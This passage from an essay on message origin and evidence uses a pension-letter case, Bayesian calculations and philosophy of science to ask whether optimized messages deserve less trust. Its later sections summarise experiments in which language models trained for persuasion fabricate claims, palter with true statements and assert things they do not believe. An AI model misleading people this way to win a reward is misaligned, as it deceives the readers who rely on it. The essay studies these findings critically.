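A more careful company could avoid much of this criticism. Before running the test, its staff read all 1,000 variants and discard any that give bad reasons or hide something savers would want to know. They then test the rest and send the one that sells best. (A developer might try to build a similar check into a system's training by penalizing bad tactics.) The company wouldn't have sent the letter if its staff had found the reasons in it bad, so it passes Klenk's original test.

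Klenk's later definition is harder to apply to this case. The company chose an honest letter over a misleading one because it aimed to reveal reasons, but it chose among honest letters to get sign-ups. An adviser who writes three honest drafts and sends the liveliest chooses in the same way, and hardly anyone would call her a manipulator. The company's motive for checking may matter too. If it discards misleading letters only because it fears a regulator's fine, Klenk's later definition may still count it as a manipulator. For Scanlon, the motive doesn't affect whether the company may send the letter.

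The company's good disposition is also only as reliable as its checks. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 variants are misleading and the staff catch 95% of them. The test then includes 35 misleading letters and 300 honest ones. If misleading letters sell much better, the winner will probably be one of the 35, and the company will send it while sincerely believing that it never sends misleading letters.

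## The reply from the population a message is drawn from

When the adviser unknowingly sends the winning draft on Tuesday, a critic can find little to object to in her knowledge or dispositions. Still, a saver who found out where the draft came from might sensibly look up the fees before signing. Suspecting that sign-up tests tend to pick letters that omit certain information would be reason enough, even if he thought no less of the adviser.

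A message population is all the messages that a given process would produce, such as every letter that sincere advisers would write about funds like this one, or every letter that would win a sign-up test. If these populations differ, the same words can be different evidence depending on which population they came from. Experiments can measure how much the populations differ in practice, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the result.

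### Two boxes and a clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the idea with an auction in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two sealed boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Signs on the boxes give evidence about which one. For example, a box with a diamond is more likely than an empty one to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out any that favour A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes, calculates what they imply, and only then writes that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

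Both sheets favour box B, but the inquirer would have written a different conclusion if the signs had been different, and the arguer only if the other owner had bid more. Over many auctions, the inquirer's conclusions would track which box held the diamond, while the arguer's would track which owner bid more. Nothing the arguer adds above the bottom line can change how often that line is right. Yudkowsky allows that the bids might carry a little information. Perhaps owners with a good case are keener to hire an advocate, or owners who fear their box is empty bid more.

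The pension company's system is like the clever arguer, because the conclusion that savers should switch came before its first letter. The adviser, like the inquirer, looked into the fund before deciding to recommend it. But she then wrote a letter in its favour, and people who write to persuade usually choose their points with the conclusion already in mind. So her recommendation may be better evidence than the reasons she lists.

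Yudkowsky intended the story mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. Someone who doesn't want to pay for new brakes can easily collect reasons why the squealing might be harmless. Yudkowsky also warns against using the story to dismiss any argument one dislikes, since if the sun is shining, it is probably daytime, even if a clever arguer mentions it.

### Filtered evidence

An arguer who isn't allowed to lie can still filter the evidence, choosing what to show and what to leave out to suit an aim. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates this with a biased coin. It comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. The listener has to work out how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

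Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. Three possible methods give very different results:

| How the speaker chose the tosses | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three tosses in advance and reported whatever they showed | 89% |
| Looked for heads and reported three of them at random | 59% |
| Reported every toss that came up heads | 6% |

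If the speaker chose which three of the ten tosses to report before seeing how they landed, the three heads are a fair sample. If the speaker reported every head, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. If the speaker went looking for three heads to report, the report is only slight evidence that the coin favours heads, because the speaker could almost always find three if it does, but could also find them about 70% of the time if it favours tails.

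The sentence is the same in each case, and it is true, but a listener who knows the speaker's method and gives it no weight is making a mistake. A reader can therefore respond differently to identical texts because of their origins without committing a fallacy. This doesn't mean that any of the speakers did something wrong.

Ignoring filtered evidence altogether would also be a mistake. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that an observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and that it is usually harder to make a convincing case for a false claim. Suppose an advocate could make a convincing case 90% of the time for a true claim and 60% of the time for a false one. Someone who gives the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 60% after hearing a convincing case.

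That small gain depends on the listener being harder to convince of falsehoods than of truths. If you are easily convinced of something false, dkl9 says, the wrong things are convincing you. A system that tests letters on real savers searches for whatever convinces them, whether or not it should. If it could find an equally convincing letter for any fund, good or bad, a saver would learn nothing about the fund from being convinced.

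In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader who signs as "g" suggests comparing an advocate's case with the one you would expect from someone that skilled if the evidence were evenly balanced. If the actual case is better than that, you become more confident in the conclusion, and if it is worse, less. By this standard, savers should expect a lot from a letter that beat 999 others. If even that letter gives only vague reasons for switching, then either the fund has few good reasons to offer or good reasons don't persuade savers to switch.

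Yudkowsky adds that your confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes and fall when the arguer stops, because you then learn that no more points are coming. A letter arrives finished, so a saver has to judge it as the best the sender could do in the space.

He also thinks that two clever arguers, one for each box, would be almost as good as one curious inquirer, which is roughly the theory behind having both a prosecution and a defence in court. A saver who also received the old fund's best letter would probably learn from it about the new fund's fees. Filtering also matters less for someone who already knows both sides of a question. A financial journalist who reads the company's letter has a good idea of what it leaves out, so she can consider whether its points are any good.

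Most savers aren't in that position, and they rarely know exactly how a sender chose what to include. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that filtered evidence causes trouble for the standard Bayesian treatment even in theory. In practice, people rely on rough rules, such as trusting advertisements less than friends.

### The pension letter and Bayes' rule

We can calculate how much a letter's origin should affect a saver who worries about fees. Suppose that 30% of funds like this one have a high fee that savers don't know about. Let $H$ stand for the fee being high, and $m$ for the arrival of a letter that doesn't mention fees. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a high fee once the letter has arrived:

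$$P(H \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(m \mid H)\,P(H) + P(m \mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}.$$

Sincere advisers, taken as a group, will usually warn clients about a high fee but often won't bother to mention a low one. Say that an adviser sends a letter without fees with probability 0.1 if the fee is high and 0.5 if it isn't. (The 0.1 allows for advisers with a blind spot, like the one in the pension case.) Then

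$$P(H \mid m) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.03}{0.38} \approx 0.08.$$

Now suppose the company's system sends the same letter with probability 0.5 whether or not the fee is high, because its test does not depend on the size of the fee. The calculation becomes $0.15/0.50$, which is 0.30, the same probability the saver had before reading the letter.

An adviser's silence about fees is therefore reassuring, but the system's silence isn't. A saver who can't tell which of them sent the letter, and who beforehand thought each equally likely to write to him, should put the chance of a high fee at about 20%. Learning that an adviser sent it would lower his estimate to 8%, and learning that the system did would raise it to 30%, even though the wording is the same.

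The omission of the fee could even be a bad sign. Suppose that variants stating a low fee sell well and variants stating a high fee sell badly. The winning letter will then omit the fee more often when the fee is high. If it does so with probability 0.8 for a high fee and 0.5 for a low one, the chance of a high fee given the letter rises to about 41%. A saver who knows this has reason to worry more after reading the letter than before.

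These percentages describe what savers should believe, and the fund is the same whichever letter they read. If its fee is high, the *adviser's* letter is the more misleading one for savers who know where each letter came from. It lowers their estimate of the chance that the fee is high from 30% to 8%, while the system's letter leaves it at 30%. By Tarsney's definition, which compares a reader's beliefs with the ones he would endorse if he were well informed, the adviser's letter would be deceptive about the fee and the system's wouldn't.

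The system's letter is equally misleading if savers think an adviser wrote it. They will take the lack of a fee warning as reassurance, even though nobody would have warned them if the fee were high. The company therefore has a motive to hide how it chose the letter, and savers have a good reason to want to know.

The calculation also complicates the same-reading version of the objection, which stipulates that the two letters have the same effect on each reader. Savers who know the letters' origins and reason well won't react to them in the same way. To keep the effects equal, we have to suppose that savers either don't know the origins or ignore them. In the mixed-up mail room they don't know, so if the two piles are the same size and every letter is silent about fees, each saver should put the chance that his letter came from an adviser at one half and the chance of a high fee at 19%. (The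 saver who arrived at 20% had also learned something from the fact that he got such a letter at all, since the system sends them more often than advisers do.)

On Tuesday, the letter passes through both filters, because the system picks the draft and the adviser decides whether to send it. Suppose she would always approve a draft that doesn't mention fees if the fee were low, but only one time in five if it were high. This five-to-one ratio is the same as when advisers write their own letters, so the chance of a high fee is again 8%, and the sign-up test makes no difference. But people may check a finished draft less carefully than they plan a letter of their own. If she would approve such a draft two times in five when the fee is high, the chance rises to about 15%. So the draft's history matters to her clients to the extent that she checks drafts less carefully than she writes letters.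 The replies from knowledge and dispositions couldn't explain why it matters even though she is completely sincere.

### When the origin stops mattering

Now suppose the saver looks at the fund's official fee schedule and sees that the fee is low. If the schedule is reliable, it no longer matters to this question whether the letter came from an adviser or a sign-up test. The schedule *screens off* the origin, which means that once he knows what is in the schedule, the origin adds no information about the fee. In symbols, with $o$ for the letter's origin and $f$ for the schedule,

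$$P(H \mid m, o, f) = P(H \mid m, f).$$

Yudkowsky makes the same point about the boxes. If you can examine them, you can add up the signs yourself and don't need to know who paid the arguer.

A less reliable check only partly screens off the origin. Suppose that savers misread fee schedules one time in ten, taking a high fee for a low one or the reverse. A saver who reads the schedule as showing a low fee should put the chance that the fee is actually high at just under 1% if an adviser sent the letter, and at about 4.5% if the system did. Reading the schedule reduces the difference the origin makes from 22 percentage points to less than four.

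The fee schedule may not show, though, whether the fund charges people for leaving early or whether its manager has just resigned, so the letter's origin is still relevant to those questions. The saver could check those too if he thought of them, but a letter that leaves out a drawback doesn't prompt him to ask about it, so the origin is most useful to people who don't know what to check.

### Picking the best of a thousand

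Fees are only one thing that a letter might leave out. A simple model shows what happens more generally when someone picks letters for their effect. Say that each draft has a persuasiveness score

$$S = Q + C,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of its reasons and $C$ is everything else that persuades, such as a note of urgency or a flattering tone. Assume that $Q$ and $C$ are independent across drafts and normally distributed, so that each follows a bell curve, with an average of zero. The system generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

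The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If $Q$ and $C$ both have a variance of 1, the total score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner scores about 4.6. Since both components vary equally, each contributes half of that, or about 2.3. In general, the winner's averages are

$$E[Q] = \frac{3.24\,\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_C^2}}, \qquad E[C] = \frac{3.24\,\sigma_C^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_C^2}},$$

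where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$ are the two variances. If drafts differ more in their other persuasive features than in their reasons, so that $C$ has a variance of 4 while $Q$ still has a variance of 1, the winner averages about 1.45 for $Q$ and 5.8 for $C$.

In both cases, the winner gives better reasons than the average draft. A critic who assumes that optimizing a letter makes its reasons worse needs a further argument, such as that good reasons and urgency compete for space. The model does support the complaint that a winner usually gets a lot of its persuasiveness from something other than reasons, and that this share is larger when drafts vary more in $C$.

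If an adviser writes ten drafts from the same pool and keeps the one with the best reasons, her letter will average about 1.54 for $Q$ and zero for $C$. When $C$ has a variance of 4, her $Q$ is slightly higher than what the system gets from 1,000 drafts, and her letter doesn't have the additional 5.8 points of urgency and flattery.

The exact figures depend on the bell curves. If a few drafts have an enormous $C$, as might happen when somebody finds a very effective scare story, the highest-scoring of a very large number of drafts will get almost all its score from $C$, and its reasons will be hardly better than average.

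They are also only averages. When $C$ has a variance of 4, about one winner in twenty has worse reasons than the average draft, and nearly half have better reasons than the letter an adviser would pick from ten. Choosing letters by sign-ups instead of by reasons changes the population the letters come from, but it doesn't change the quality of any particular text. If the winning letter matches the adviser's word for word, the two have the same $Q$, and the same $C$ for the same readers. Someone who can judge the reasons accurately just by reading the letter therefore learns nothing more about their quality from its origin.

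Most people can't separate the two components so neatly. Suppose a saver can tell how persuasive he finds a letter but not how much of that comes from its reasons. He gives it a score of 7.25, which is typical of a winner when $C$ has a variance of 4. His best estimate of its quality is 1.45 if he knows that it won a sign-up test, and about 2 if he knows that an adviser picked it from ten drafts for its reasons. He can give both estimates without thinking that the same text has two different qualities, because he has different evidence about its quality in each case.

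A letter's origin can therefore be informative on two kinds of question. Some depend on facts that the text leaves open, such as how high the fees are. Others depend on features of the text that a reader can't assess, such as how much of its appeal comes from flattery. The origin adds nothing on matters that the text settles and the reader can see. For example, a critic who points to an obvious non sequitur in the system's letter has to accept that the adviser's letter contains it too.

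### Theories built to fit their data

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about whether data support a theory less when a scientist designed the theory to fit them, which philosophers call *accommodation*, than when the theory *predicted* them. This looks much like the question about identical letters, because a theory's content is the same however anyone came up with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how John Stuart Mill ridiculed the idea that successful predictions deserve special weight. John Maynard Keynes later called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". He thought that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis seem better supported. In his view, a hypothesis that was only a guess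 gains nothing from coming first.

*Strong predictivism* is the view that prediction is better in itself. *Weak predictivism* holds only that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that counts in a theory's favour. Strong predictivism has few supporters, but some philosophers consider the weak version uncontroversial. The reply from populations resembles weak predictivism because it treats a letter's origin as a sign of other things that matter to the reader.

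A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher comes close to the case of identical messages. Two people each produce a list of 100 coin tosses. One of them watches the first 99 tosses, which look random, writes down the results and adds "heads" for the 100th. The other writes the whole list before the first toss, and the first 99 entries turn out to be right. The lists are identical, but most of us would trust the second person far more about the 100th toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is $(1/2)^{99}$, so this person much more likely has some reliable method of prediction, however odd that would be.

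The origin matters here because we can't tell from the list how the coin will land. After the 100th toss, we can check the last entry directly, and it no longer matters who wrote it. Marc Lange varies the case so that the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people put tails for the 100th. We then trust them about equally, because anybody can see the pattern and extend it to the next toss.

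In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober suggest that the trouble with accommodation is *overfitting*. Real data contain random errors, so a theory that fits them extremely closely has probably fitted some of the errors too, and will predict badly in future. A theory with more adjustable parameters can fit almost anything, and one way to correct for this is the Akaike score,

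$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. For instance, a theory that fits with a log-probability of −40 using ten parameters scores −50. One that fits a little less well, at −45, but uses only three parameters scores −48, so we should expect it to predict better.

Their example has two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all of it before proposing a theory. If we don't know what their theories are or how they arrived at them, Penny's success is some evidence that she didn't overfit. But if they propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare the theories' scores, it makes no difference who predicted what, because the theory itself screens off its history on the question of overfitting.

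Tests of letters can overfit as well. Suppose a company sends each of 1,000 variants of a letter to 500 savers, and 3% of savers would sign up whichever one they got. The average variant brings in 15 sign-ups, but the luckiest will probably bring in about 28, an apparent rate of 5.6%. The company might then mistake an ordinary letter for a brilliant one. This error poses little risk to a saver, since luck in the test doesn't make the letter any more persuasive to him.

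Hitchcock and Sober propose that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A company can guard against it by testing the winning letter again on new savers. This protects the company but not the savers, because a letter that won by making people anxious will make new readers anxious too and pass the second test. In the model, retesting removes the luck from a letter's score but leaves $C$ unchanged.

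Hitchcock and Sober's argument relies on two inequalities about how likely accurate predictions are under different assumptions. Wang-Yen Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, sees no good reason to accept the second and thinks that part of the argument surprisingly favours accommodation. Similarly, a critic of optimized letters needs some reason to think that misleading letters are more common among the winners.

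Peter Lipton gives a reason why a theory's history might matter even to people who can read the theory. Scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory is coherent, and someone who has adjusted a theory to fit awkward data may sincerely think the result is natural. Colleagues can treat the adjustment as a warning that the theory may be a fudge. Savers are surely worse at judging financial arguments than scientists are at judging theories, so they have at least as much reason to use such warnings.

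In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025), Finnur Dellsén argues that a history of accommodation can sometimes be an advantage. Dellsén points out that a scientist who has already made a prediction has a motive to fake or adjust the data to match it. A scientist who gathers the data first, and then looks for a theory that fits, has no theory to protect. Data that a theory accommodates are therefore less likely to be fraudulent, other things being equal. The fraud needn't be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, although N-rays don't exist.

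To show how this affects the theory, Dellsén uses a rule for updating beliefs when the evidence is uncertain:

$$P_{\text{new}}(T) = P(T \mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D) + P(T \mid \text{not }D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not }D),$$

where $T$ is the theory and $D$ is the statement that the data are accurate. Suppose that the theory is 80% likely if the data are accurate and 30% likely if they aren't. If we are 95% sure of the data because the theory accommodated them, the theory is 77.5% likely. If we are only 85% sure because the scientist had predicted them, it is 72.5% likely.

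The advantage practically disappears if you collected the data yourself, since you know whether you faked them. It can also coexist with the advantages of prediction. Dellsén thinks most real cases involve both, and that there is usually no obvious way to tell which is greater.

This does not seem to help the pension company, even though its system fitted its letter to savers' responses much as Annie fitted her theory to data. Dellsén's accommodating scientist is trustworthy because she lets the data determine her conclusion, whereas the company's system adjusts everything except its conclusion, which is always that savers should switch. In that respect it is more like the scientist who has already made a prediction and needs the data to agree, or the arguer who has already written the bottom line.

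Sincere people can be in the same position. An adviser who has recommended a fund for years has a reputation to protect, and may remember its returns as better than they were. A system that can only copy figures from the fund's records won't make that mistake. If the letter gives the fund's return as 6% a year and savers can't check, they might do better to trust the system about that figure and the adviser about whether the fees are a concern.

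## What experiments show about messages optimized for persuasion

A saver who trusts the system's letter less than an adviser's assumes that sign-up tests pick misleading letters more often than sincere advisers write them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but several research teams have trained or instructed language models to persuade and then checked what the models wrote. Some also tested whether a model can identify its own false claims, which matters to anyone who thinks a sender is dishonest only if it knows its claims are false.

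None of these experiments compares an optimized text with an identical sincere one, so we can't use them to decide between the two pension letters. They do give some idea of how much the message populations differ. Wei and colleagues, and El and Zou, trained their models on the reactions of other language models, while Hackenburg and colleagues and Google DeepMind tested theirs on people.

### Training on simulated readers

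Wei and colleagues built mock trials from Old Bailey records. The evidence in each case is fixed, so any claim the prosecutor makes about the case that has no basis in the evidence can be counted as fabricated. Against a stubborn juror, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six, or over two per round.

The reward was almost entirely the shift in the juror's belief, so lying itself wasn't rewarded. Logical appeals and other legitimate tactics were also associated with larger shifts, so training created an incentive for good arguments as well as fabrications. The simple model of picking the best of a thousand drafts predicts the same mixture.

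Wei and colleagues then penalized misaligned tactics such as fabrication. The penalties cut these tactics by more than half, and training still made the prosecutor more persuasive, though less so than training without penalties. So it is a mistake to treat all optimized messages as one group. If two companies trained systems to sell pensions, the one that penalized fabrication would send out far fewer made-up claims. It would probably also sell fewer pensions, which is a reason to worry that companies won't use such penalties.

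El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern outside the courtroom. They had language models compete for simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts, and trained the models on the audiences' reactions. After training, the models' messages did better with the audiences but were also more misleading.

| Setting | Gain after training | What increased with it |
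|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% in sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% in vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% in engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but that is a relative increase. If it rose from 1% of posts to 3%, most posts would still contain none. Populist rhetoric also needn't mislead anyone. It is more worrying that these problems appeared even though El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

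It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to human readers. A language model playing a juror may believe things that a person would doubt, and training favors whatever persuades that particular juror. If the simulated juror readily believed surprise witnesses, the prosecutor would learn to produce them, even though a human juror might become suspicious of so many.

### Persuasion and accuracy with human readers

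Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments on people, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. A language model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots had made. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims (a correlation of 0.84).

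Most of the claims were rated accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100. But several changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, of four changes the researchers compared.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the candidate reply with the highest predicted effect (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
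| Training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a large Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

Choosing among candidate replies is the closest of these methods to what the pension company does. It raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by almost a third, from a base of 7.3 points, and the share of inaccurate claims by about two percentage points. This difference in accuracy between the populations is real but small, so someone who learned only that a chatbot had picked its replies this way should trust each claim very slightly less.

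The same method helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 less, adding about 0.6 points to a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the candidate replies from these models may have been too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

Training models on successful conversations made them more accurate but not reliably more persuasive. So an attempt to make messages persuasive can make them more truthful, at least when the attempt fails. The biggest loss of accuracy came with OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what those changes were, so we can't attribute the loss to training for persuasion.

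The researchers also varied the chatbots' instructions. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. But under this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which only 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

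Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The chatbot would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

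### Whether the falsehoods do the persuading

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* (2025), a news item from one of the universities involved, reports on a study in which the most persuasive conditions had lower accuracy. Once the researchers took account of the total number of claims, they found no evidence that additional inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. The news item describes the most persuasive arguments as tending to be the least accurate, which comes close to saying that falsehoods make optimized messages work. But lower accuracy in a condition doesn't show that the inaccurate arguments within it were the ones that persuaded people.

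In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also took part in the study, suggests another explanation. A model that packs its replies with information may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. If so, the falsehoods are a byproduct of including so much information. The Llama model that was told to make things up became no more persuasive, which seems to support this. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so this was a rather weak test of how persuasive wholesale invention would be.

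Falsehoods are more common in the most persuasive conversations, whether they cause the persuasion or are a byproduct of it, so the distinction hardly matters to a reader deciding how much to trust a claim. It does matter on Pepp and colleagues' account of manipulation, which depends on whether a feature is there *because* it bypasses people's reasoning. A false claim made because the true ones had run out doesn't obviously meet that condition.

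Later experiments make the byproduct explanation more plausible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

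Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So knowing where a message came from could help them.

But the fact that an AI wrote a message is poor evidence that it is inaccurate. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so knowing which model wrote the message helps much more. The human persuaders were, in a sense, also optimizing for persuasion. They argued for assigned positions rather than giving sincere advice, and many could earn bonuses for changing people's minds.

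### Counting manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind looked for manipulative tactics rather than falsehoods in nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered subjects including investments and dietary supplements. Some participants talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, others talked to a model whose instructions didn't ask for manipulation, and a third group had no AI conversation. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

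DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that the model used manipulative tactics most often when told to, but that using them more often did not consistently make it more effective. King adds that success in one area didn't predict success in another, and that the model was least effective on health.

This challenges the view that a message selected for its effect must be full of manipulation. If manipulative tactics don't reliably work, picking whatever works won't reliably pick them. However, a total count can hide differences between tactics. King notes that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, and a sign-up test would tend to pick those even if most of the others were useless. DeepMind's model was also following instructions and hadn't been trained on what persuaded people, so the study can't show which tactics such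 training would favour.

### Misleading people with true claims

The pension letter contains no false sentences, so a fact-checker scoring it claim by claim would give it full marks. The experiments on accuracy therefore don't measure the letter's main fault, which is that it leaves out the fees.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, come closer to it. They asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. The ordinary version of the model raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.9 when arguing against it.

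In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing against the theory stayed about the same, at 11.2 points, but the effect of arguing for it fell to 4.8. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of those conversations. Sometimes it began by supporting the theory, brought in accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the conspiracy, it was much less convincing than before.

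That still leaves 4.8 points. The claims in favour of conspiracies scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy on average, almost the same as the claims against them, so the model seems to have misled people largely by choosing and arranging truths. Using true statements to create a false impression is called *paltering*. If letters work the same way, a pension company that cut every false sentence from its letters would remove much of what misleads savers, but not all of it.

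The truthfulness instruction worked much better here than it did for El and Zou, whose models became more deceptive despite being told to be truthful. The obvious difference is that El and Zou then trained their models on what won over an audience, whereas Costello and colleagues only gave instructions. An instruction may work until the model is rewarded for ignoring it, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

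There is some evidence that training can encourage paltering in particular. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small Llama models acting as shopping assistants. The assistant could see some or all of a product's features, while the customer could see only the price. The training rewarded customer satisfaction rather than persuasion, but the two are close in a shop because customers like to hear that the cheapest product has what they want. In one of the paper's examples of paltering, which closely resembles the pension letter, an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.

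Paltering increased by 57.8% after training, the largest rise among the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked. It also became the most harmful kind, as the estimated loss to a customer from a reply that used it rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. But paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two other sets of questions unrelated to the shop. The labels may also be unreliable, because a language model assigned them, and people who labelled examples agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. If people can't agree on when a true statement is misleading, it will be hard to measure how much more common such statements are among optimized messages.

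### Whether the model can tell

Liang and colleagues also examined what the shopping assistant "believed" about the products. They asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to an answer as its degree of belief. Then they compared these beliefs with what it told customers, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true:

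$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a statement, $y$ is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it tells the customer the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. If the model asserts exactly what it believes, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. The index is also 0 if the model always asserts the opposite of what it believes, because lying requires keeping track of the truth. If the model's assertions are unrelated to its beliefs, the index is 1.

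The index rose by about 0.29 after training. When the model had information that the cheapest product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it said the product had the feature 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%. When it had no information either way, it made the same claim 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Its answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't deteriorate in the same way, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

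This resembles the indifference Klenk describes, though it is indifference to truth rather than to reasons. It is also evidence that a system can mislead people even when it has the relevant information, so ignorance would be a poor excuse.

Wei and colleagues got a less clear-cut result when they tested whether their models could recognize their own fabrications. The models got worse at this as training went on, so the prosecutor that fabricated the most was also less able to recognize its fabrications. Anyone who judges senders by what they know would have to judge it more leniently as its behaviour got worse.

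The results of the two papers can both be true. The shopping assistant only had to report one feature of one product, while the prosecutor had to separate its own inventions from the evidence in a criminal case. Training for persuasion may also change a model in a way that training for satisfaction doesn't.

Wei and colleagues found that models that could detect fabrications almost perfectly barely changed their tactics. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the fabrications, and removing it would do little to prevent them if the reward stays the same. A company could still use such a model to check every letter and discard the ones that contain fabrications, whether or not the model that writes the letters would have done so.

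Costello and colleagues go further, arguing that GPT-4o must have known which claims were false, because it avoided them when told to be truthful. This is plausible, but a model could also become more accurate by keeping to well-known facts, without identifying any particular claim as false.

### Telling readers where a message came from

To test whether readers actually adjust for a message's origin, researchers have kept the message or the chatbot the same and changed what they told people about it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

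Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative label. They had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who got no notice and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, among those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the notice and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its aim.

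The plain AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who got no notice, realized that they had been talking to an AI. Learning what the chatbot was for did make a difference. We can't tell how much of that difference came from the aim itself and how much from the instruction to conceal it, since the same notice revealed both. A pension company's letter might not lose half its effect if the company openly said "we chose this letter because it brought in the most sign-ups."

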